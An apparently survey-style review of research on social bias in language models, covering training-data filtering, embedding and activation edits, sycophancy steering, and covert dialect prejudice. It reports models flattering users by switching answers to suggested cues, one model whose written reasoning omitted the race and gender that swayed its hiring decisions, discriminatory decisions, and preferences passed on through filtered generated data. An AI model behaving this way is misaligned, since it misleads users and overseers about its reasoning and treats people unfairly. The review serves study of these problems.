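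### Adding sentences instead of removing them

Developers can also rebalance a collection by adding text. In counterfactual augmentation, a program finds each sentence that mentions a group and adds a copy with the groups swapped. For example, it adds "The nurse finished his shift" to a collection that contains "The nurse finished her shift", and the model trains on both. If the original collection has 90 such sentences with "her" and 10 with "his", the expanded one has 100 of each. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5.

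Swapping gendered words in the training data weakens the association that leads a model to pick the woman in the café as the nurse. But a program that swaps them indiscriminately also adds factual errors. It turns "90% of nurses are women" into "90% of nurses are men", and gives Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes to a man. To avoid this, the program would have to recognise statistics and named people and leave them unchanged.

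### Whose text the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using a program that guesses a document's dialect from its words. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of the deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

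The list was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 filtered by Perspective toxicity score. The thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They gave each model harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 44% of the prompts with the unfiltered model and 17% with the most strictly filtered model. Human raters also found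 the filtered models less toxic.

The strictest filter made the model about as good at predicting text as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. It also created disparities that training on the unfiltered text had not. Before filtering, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

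*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern when GPT-2 was detoxified after pretraining. The study measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minorities.

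Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Raters who don't know African American English often wrongly label it toxic. Much real abuse also mentions the minorities it targets, so a classifier can learn to treat mentions of those groups as a sign of abuse. A filter built on such labels, though meant to remove prejudice, passes the raters' prejudices on to the model.

Some of this persists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These are not shares of all sentences mentioning each group.

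Stranisci and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. C4's list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while a trained classifier flagged 8.1%. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The audit is good evidence against C4's word list but weaker evidence against filtering in general.

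### What cleaner text does to a model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but do worse on question-answering tests. Removing low-quality documents improved their answers but made their text more toxic. Books help explain this, because they contained high-quality text but were the most toxic part of one collection, so a developer who keeps text that resembles books will also keep a lot of toxic text.

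Toxicity is only loosely related to the kinds of bias in the nurse example. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery tested social bias more directly in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), by pretraining small models on 100 million words and varying only the text. They scored bias by how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or word than to its counterpart, with 50% counting as unbiased.

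About 3.4% of the training sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them clearly reduced the bias score and slightly reduced the models' general performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the content of the deleted sentences contributed to the drop in bias.

Trhlik and colleagues also tried counterfactual augmentation for gender, which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. This made the corpus 59% larger and reduced bias, while duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only a little. In another test, they used a language model to swap references to race and gender at random throughout the corpus. This reduced bias more than the added copies did and did not harm performance.

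These controls make the study good evidence that the text causes part of the bias and that changing the text reduces it. The study is less informative about chat assistants because its models fill in missing words instead of writing answers, and because a model's preferences between sentences predict its decisions poorly. The study also doesn't test whether the benefit would persist after post-training.

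A 2025 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues suggests that the cleanest text may not be best for training a model that will be modified later. They trained small models on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting their activations. With a moderate amount of 4chan text, the adjusted models were less toxic than adjusted models trained on C4 alone.

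This doesn't contradict Trhlik and colleagues, who measured models straight after pretraining. Welbl and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence of it, since a toxicity detector built on their most strictly filtered model worked slightly worse than one built on the unfiltered model. It is unclear whether the result extends to bias, because abuse on 4chan is blatant and a model might not represent a polite stereotype as distinctly.

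### Removing a topic and removing a tilt

Filtering works best on a narrow subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked the knowledge but showed no decline in other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted this much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after pretraining. The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

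Knowledge of this kind appears in a small number of documents with a distinctive vocabulary. If a filter removes those documents, the model has no other source. Prejudice can also appear in identifiable documents, such as racist tracts, but much of it comes from how often different things appear across documents that are individually unobjectionable.

For example, Dodge and colleagues report that UnifiedQA, a model whose pretraining used C4, tended to choose "Jewish" over "Arab" for favourable descriptions and the reverse for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". Most of the loaded words were positive in both cases, so the bias appears only when the two are compared.

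About 1.2 million loaded words appeared near "Arab", and roughly 412,000 of them were negative. To raise the positive share to 73.2%, a developer would have to remove about 123,000 of the negative ones, or 30%. No blocklist or toxicity score can identify which ones to remove. Many probably come from accurate reports of wars, and deleting those would leave the model with less information about the Middle East. The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, but Dodge and colleagues noted that choosing sources to control many biases at once would be very hard. They also had not shown that these proportions caused UnifiedQA's bias.

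Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of cause in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after using a classifier to remove potentially hateful content. They then scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on scales from −10 to 10. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved a model's scores in that direction. In the most striking shift, RoBERTa's score on social issues, where lower is more liberal, fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

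Most of the shifts were much smaller. On social issues, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points, and news text moved it by 0.64. Even so, the experiment shows that text can carry a political slant after a filter has removed the hate speech. It also suggests that developers could adjust the slant by changing the mix of sources, but they would first have to decide which mix is right.

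Text written by a language model can pass on that model's preferences even after filtering. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A filter that looks for references to owls could not have prevented this, because the data contained none.

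The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so it does not suggest that ordinary web pages carry hidden prejudices in this way. It does matter for developers who train a model on the output of a closely related one. Machine-written text can also cause problems in more ordinary ways. When Trhlik and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites added Llama's own style and biases.

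### Selecting text for factual accuracy

A simple word list can't filter out false statements, because pages that correct the myth about the Great Wall use the same words as pages that repeat it. A quality score may do better without judging individual claims, because textbooks get more facts right than trivia pages do. In the earlier example, 70% of the texts repeated the myth. If a filter removed half of those and none of the accurate ones, the myth's share would fall to 54% (35/65), and the model would still favour it. If the filter removed nine tenths, the share would fall to 19% (7/37).

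Even a perfect filter can't add facts that are missing from the training text, such as a stranger's birthday. Some rare facts do appear in the text, but the model gives a more common answer instead, such as "America" rather than "Namibia".

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to correct this in *PretrainRL* by changing the training itself. In their example, the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in the corpus a thousand times as often as the statement that brand B's are blue. A model can do well on such text by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand.

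Their method starts with questions whose answers are known. They have the model generate many candidate answers and pick out the wrong ones that it produces most often for that type of question. They then continue training on pairs of answers, one right ($o^+$) and one wrong ($o^-$). If $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer and $\pi_0$ the probability it gave at the start, the loss for a pair is

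$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}, \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(o^+)}{\pi_0(o^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(o^-)}{\pi_0(o^-)}$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1. The quantity $m$ measures how far training has raised the right answer relative to the wrong one, and a larger $m$ gives a smaller loss. But $m$ also grows if the wrong answer becomes less probable and the right one stays where it was. That is a serious problem when the right answer starts out extremely improbable. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the right answer, which pushes its probability up directly.

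They tested each part on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, with the base model Qwen3-4B:

| Continued training | Right answers on PopQA |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| Comparison of right and wrong answers only | 9.7% |
| Cross-entropy on right answers only | 30.0% |
| Both | 37.7% |

Most of the gain came from showing the model the right answers, and training it against the common wrong ones added almost 8 points. With both methods, the larger Qwen3-14B's score rose from 19.4% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but Qwen3-4B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

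Despite its name, PretrainRL starts from base models that are already pretrained. The training also used about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, so the scores probably reflect a good deal of memorisation and give little evidence of accuracy on facts outside the training set. The method is interesting mainly because it compares the model's answer with the truth, which the cross-entropy loss does not do. Like other training on checked answers, it needs a set of correct answers, which Liu and colleagues had because they used collections of structured facts.

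### Filters that outsiders cannot examine

Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's blocklist removed because C4's makers had published their procedure. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of many prominent models did not document how they selected their data. Developers who did usually named their filters without explaining why they chose them or what effect the filters had.

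Outsiders therefore generally don't know which classifiers the developer of a commercial assistant used, where it set the thresholds, or whether it rebalanced the text, so they can't calculate how much African American English the filters deleted. If a new model shows less bias than its predecessor, they can't tell whether the cause was cleaner text or better post-training. The published experiments are a poor substitute for this information, because the largest models pretrained from scratch in the filtering studies above had 6.9 billion parameters and were tested for knowledge of biological weapons rather than social bias.

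A developer could answer some of these questions without releasing its training text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. A developer that filters with a classifier could publish the same figures, measured at the threshold it used, to show which groups the classifier removes text about most often.

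## Removing bias from a model's internal representations

Only the developer can filter a model's training text, and this has to happen before pretraining. Anyone with the model's weights can instead change the numbers that the finished model computes. If some of those numbers represent a person's gender, removing them might stop gender from affecting the output, whatever the training text contained.

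### Gender as a direction

A word embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The direction from "he" to "she" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", and researchers call this the gender direction. The truth probes described earlier apply the same idea to a model's activations.

Let $g$ be an arrow of length 1 in the gender direction, pointing towards the female end. For a word with embedding $w$, the dot product $w \cdot g$ (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) measures how far the word leans that way. Subtracting that much of $g$ removes the lean:

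$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Suppose $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the vector for "nurse" is $w = (2, 1)$. Then $w \cdot g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and $w' = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The lean is now $w' \cdot g = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. If "she" and "he" differ only along $g$, the edited "nurse" has the same dot product with both.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this projection to embeddings of 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. The embeddings produced the analogy in the title. The researchers computed $g$ from ten word pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, because a single pair can be misleading. For example, "man" is also a verb and a word for humanity. They left alone words like "queen", which are gendered by definition, and removed the gender component from the rest and rescaled each result to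 length 1.

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally close to "babysit". This removes a useful distinction, because only "grandfather" is also used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

American crowd workers judged 19% of the embeddings' top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The original embeddings gave "nurse" as the female counterpart of "doctor", while the edited ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

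### What the remaining geometry gave away

Bias can also link two words that are both neutral by definition. In the original embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the edit improved this example, but found it hard to measure the effect in general.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the old grouping survived. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most male, and used a standard algorithm to sort the edited embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before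 the edit. Guessing would give 50%.

So much of the bias survived because projection changes the distance between two words only if they differ along $g$. Two words that leaned female by the same amount are as far apart afterwards as before, apart from the rescaling. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the edit mostly hid the bias. Their figures slightly overstate the case, because some words with the same gender bias are also related in meaning, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. A fair embedding might therefore also score above 50%. But they were right to worry that a program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to mark down applicants whose résumés contain words from the female cluster, without using the gender direction.

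### What the guarantees cover

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and applies a cutoff. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained such a classifier to predict gender from word embeddings, removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still predicted gender correctly 85.0% of the time.

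Running that many rounds also removes a lot of other information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection, chosen from the groups' average vectors, protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed the other similarities less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every group has the same average vector, no linear predictor can get a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores the vector and always gives the groups' overall shares. This is because a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so equal average vectors give all groups the same average score. They also proved the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear predictor can do better than that. Their method, LEACE, makes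 the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance.

Edited vectors can reveal gender even when their averages are the same for men and women. Suppose one number in the vectors is 0 for every man, but 1 for three-quarters of women and −3 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds if the other numbers carry no information about gender. Yet a rule that checks whether the number is 0 identifies every woman. Simply ranking people by this number also puts a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal.

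The guarantee can also fail within a subgroup, as Ravfogel and colleagues warned. Suppose that on some feature of the representation, women average 1 among nurses and −1 among surgeons, and men the reverse. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same average over the whole data set, but their averages differ by 2 within each profession.

This gap probably affected a test of LEACE on short biographies. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, turned each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the person's profession. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. The edit reduced the typical difference from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, the difference rose to 0.158, which undid about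 two thirds of the improvement.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. But removing only linear information can have large effects on a language model. When they removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The model evidently relied heavily on linear information about grammar, and it may use information about gender in the same way.

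### Bias scores and later tasks

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five techniques on complete language models. Two of them, SentenceDebias and the iterative projection of Ravfogel and colleagues, edit representations. SentenceDebias extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to sentences. The survey's tests include SEAT and StereoSet. SEAT applies the embedding association test to sentences, and a score of 0 means no association. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped word to an alternative, such as "Mexican" to "American" after "our housekeeper is". A score of 50% counts as unbiased.

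| Model and edit | Gender, SEAT | Gender, StereoSet | Race, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 0.620 | 60.28% | 57.03% |
| BERT, iterative projection | 0.204 | 57.25% | 57.29% |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37% | 57.78% |
| GPT-2, unedited | 0.113 | 62.65% | 58.90% |
| GPT-2, iterative projection | 0.119 | 60.17% | 58.96% |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05% | 56.43% |

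SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's gender bias on SEAT but gave the model the best gender score on StereoSet. The unedited GPT-2 had shown no statistically significant gender bias on SEAT, which led Meade and colleagues to question the test's reliability. On race, three of the four edited models scored slightly worse on StereoSet than the originals.

Lower bias scores also often came with worse language modelling. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that chose words at random would get a perfect score of 50% on StereoSet. The benchmark therefore also offers an unrelated word, such as "computer" for the housekeeper, and records how often the model rates a meaningful word as more likely. Self-Debias, the technique that did best overall, changes the model's word probabilities rather than its representations. It prompts the model to write discriminatory text, notes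 which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real answer.

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for a particular task, which may undo earlier edits made to reduce bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues tested this on two classification tasks and found that reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to make the fine-tuned classifier less discriminatory. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the classifier's disparities.

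*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reached a more hopeful conclusion from four tasks, including hate speech detection and predicting occupations from biographies. But its method first fine-tuned the model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, and this may carry over better than changing the pretrained model's general associations.

### A hiring test with realistic details

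In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested decisions instead of associations. They gave language models real résumés, with names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, the four open-weight models' interview rates differed between groups by less than 2 percentage points.

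They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

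Asking the commercial models to reason in writing first removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to select only the top 10% of applicants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

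For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of artificial decision scenarios and computed each model's average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, rescaled and set to length 1, gave a direction $u$. They then applied this change at every layer and every token:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is an activation vector and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If the averages are 5 and 3, the edit sets every activation's position along $u$ to 4. The older formula would set it to 0, which may be far from any value the rest of the network normally receives. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

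The edit kept every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. It also affected more than the models' response to names. When anonymised résumés mentioned an alumni group, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though alumni groups had not been used to find the directions.

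The loss in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is much better evidence than a lower association score, because the measured outcome is the decision itself. But it covers only two racial groups, two genders and IT résumés, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The commercial models were not edited because the method needs access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks also cite less successful work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan on smaller models, in which an internal edit removed only about half of the racial bias and transferred poorly to differently worded prompts.

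Treating matched résumés equally also leaves other kinds of unfairness in place, such as the penalty for gaps in employment discussed earlier. An edit that suits a hiring tool could harm a general assistant, which may need to consider a patient's sex when answering a medical question.

### Steering against sycophancy

A model can also be biased towards an answer that the prompt hints at. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues studied seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's remark that the answer is C and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and separated the cases where it switched to the suggested answer from those where it didn't.

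For each cue, Gupta and colleagues took the difference between the average activations in these two sets as a direction, then subtracted a fixed multiple of it at the point where the model chooses its answer. For each model, they picked the multiple that corrected the most switched answers while preserving at least 90% of those that had stayed correct. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of answers that the cue must switch for the edit to correct more answers than it spoils.

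| Model | Switched answers corrected | Correct answers preserved | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 33% |

Subtracting a random direction corrected under 5%, so these directions do affect the answers. But most switched answers stayed wrong, and on Mistral the edit does more harm than good unless the cue has switched at least 42% of the answers. Leaving the edit on all the time also made the models lose a few correct answers on prompts that contained no cue.

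A single edit would also not cover every kind of cue. Gupta and colleagues tried one cue's direction against another cue on only two models, where it helped, but less than the matching direction did. All these results are for single-letter answers. In a pilot with written reasoning, the directions were much weaker and mostly unrelated to those found for single-letter answers.

The same paper contains evidence that this bias does not come from human text. Four of the five base models switched answers less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the intermediate stages, the share of switched answers rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The exception was Qwen's base model, which switched more often than its post-trained version, possibly because its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its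 pretraining text and write some of it. For most of these models, then, changing the post-training would address the problem closer to its source than editing the activations would.

### Whether anything learns after the edit

Information that survives an edit matters most if someone trains on the edited vectors. Gonen and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the edited word embeddings, and Belrose and colleagues refitted theirs on the edited biographies. A classifier trained after the edit learns whatever association with gender is left. In the hiring experiment, nobody trained anything after the edit. The model's later layers had learned to use race and gender in a particular form, and they could not learn another once the edit removed it. This is probably why the decisions stayed nearly even, although a nonlinear probe might still have recovered an applicant's race from the activations.

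An edit can therefore remove a bias from a fixed model's decisions without removing all the information behind it. Showing this requires testing the model's decisions with cues that weren't used to find the direction, such as the college affiliations. A low score along $g$ is not evidence, because the formula makes it zero. If an employer later fine-tunes the edited model on its own past hiring decisions, the earlier test results no longer apply, because the model may learn to use the remaining information.

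## Fine-tuning and instructing models against bias

Besides editing a model's activations, which leaves its weights unchanged, developers can train the weights further or instruct the model in its prompt. Both methods clearly reduce overt prejudice in the model's output. It is harder to tell whether they also reduce covert bias, which appears only when a text implies someone's group without naming it.

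### What each method changes

A model may be asked whether the man or the woman in a café was the nurse, when the story it was given doesn't say. Supervised fine-tuning on many such questions, each paired with the answer "The story doesn't say", makes the words of that answer more probable.

Preference training uses two responses to the same question, here "The story doesn't say" and "The woman", and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. An instruction such as "Do not rely on stereotypes" is more text for the model to continue. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects only the conversations that include it.

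A model trained on café questions might learn not to infer people's jobs from their gender, or it might instead learn to answer "The story doesn't say" when asked about two people with no evidence about either. These lessons fit the training examples equally well and lead to different behaviour only when the model is given a different task, such as assigning shifts or judging an applicant.

Post-training reduces open prejudice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but those from only some of the post-trained models did.

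### Dialect without a named race

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this method to language models. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English and measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English, so that only the dialect differed.

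The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' adjectives with those Americans chose for African Americans in surveys since 1933. When asked about African Americans directly, the models gave adjectives most like those of the 2012 survey, the most favourable one. When dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, their adjectives were most like those of 1933. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two trained with human feedback, gave only positive adjectives when asked directly and only negative ones when judging by dialect.

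The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of Standardized American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standardized American English speakers.

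To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive:

| Adjectives | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, about speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The difference between the overt and covert adjectives grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points because the overt ones improved. The small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore supports the claim that human feedback did not change covert prejudice, but not the paper's suggestion that models trained this way are more covertly prejudiced. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differed in ways other than human feedback.

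Courts don't decide cases based on a tweet, so these conviction rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real case file. The evidence that the dialect itself affects the models' judgments is much stronger. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard English is an unlikely explanation.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Developers could add pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and reward the model for judging their writers alike. The study did not test this, but its explanation suggests that covert prejudice persists because such examples are missing, and that training could reduce it.

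### From associations to decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the implicit association test for use in a prompt. The journal PNAS published the work as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). The researchers gave a model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and asked it to write one of the labels after each word. For female label $f$ and male label $m$, the score is

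$$\frac{N(f, \text{female-typed})}{N(f)} + \frac{N(m, \text{male-typed})}{N(m)} - 1$$

where $N(f)$ is the number of words given the female label and $N(f, \text{female-typed})$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. In one trial, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. That gives $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$. In another, it put "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

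GPT-4 did very well on earlier tests of overt bias, answering 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly. But Bai and colleagues tested eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and across the models they found stereotyped associations for 19 of them.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that there is mixed evidence on whether association tests predict behaviour, both in people and in language models, so they also tested the models' decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive post. When asked which of two workshops each member of a married couple, Julia and Ben, should lead, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings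 and Ben the one on management. The models as a group again showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the association test.

To link the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both in one prompt. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%. But GPT-4 had just written its associations into the same text, and a model that continues text consistently might base its decision on them. The correlation would be more convincing if the tests had been run in separate prompts.

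GPT-4 was also much less biased when it had to answer yes or no about one person. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time. The comparative tasks force a model to give someone the less attractive option, so even a weak association can determine who gets it.

Given Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts, models favoured Black and female applicants, the opposite of what these associations would predict. An association score is therefore a reason to test a model's decisions, but a poor guide to what those decisions will be.

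### When "black" may mean a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. They asked the models whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, and separately asked them to pair such words with "black" or "white". An unbiased model would reject the statements and pair the words at random, choosing "black" about 50% of the time.

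| Version and wording | Agreed with biased statement | Made biased pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Base, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Post-trained, "black" and "white" | 8.1% | 91.4% |
| Post-trained, names suggesting race | not given here | 38.5% |

Post-training appeared to make covert bias much worse in tests that used the words "black" and "white", which can also refer to colours. The post-trained model's rate was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt was explicitly about colours. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell below 50%, which indicates a moderate bias in the opposite direction.

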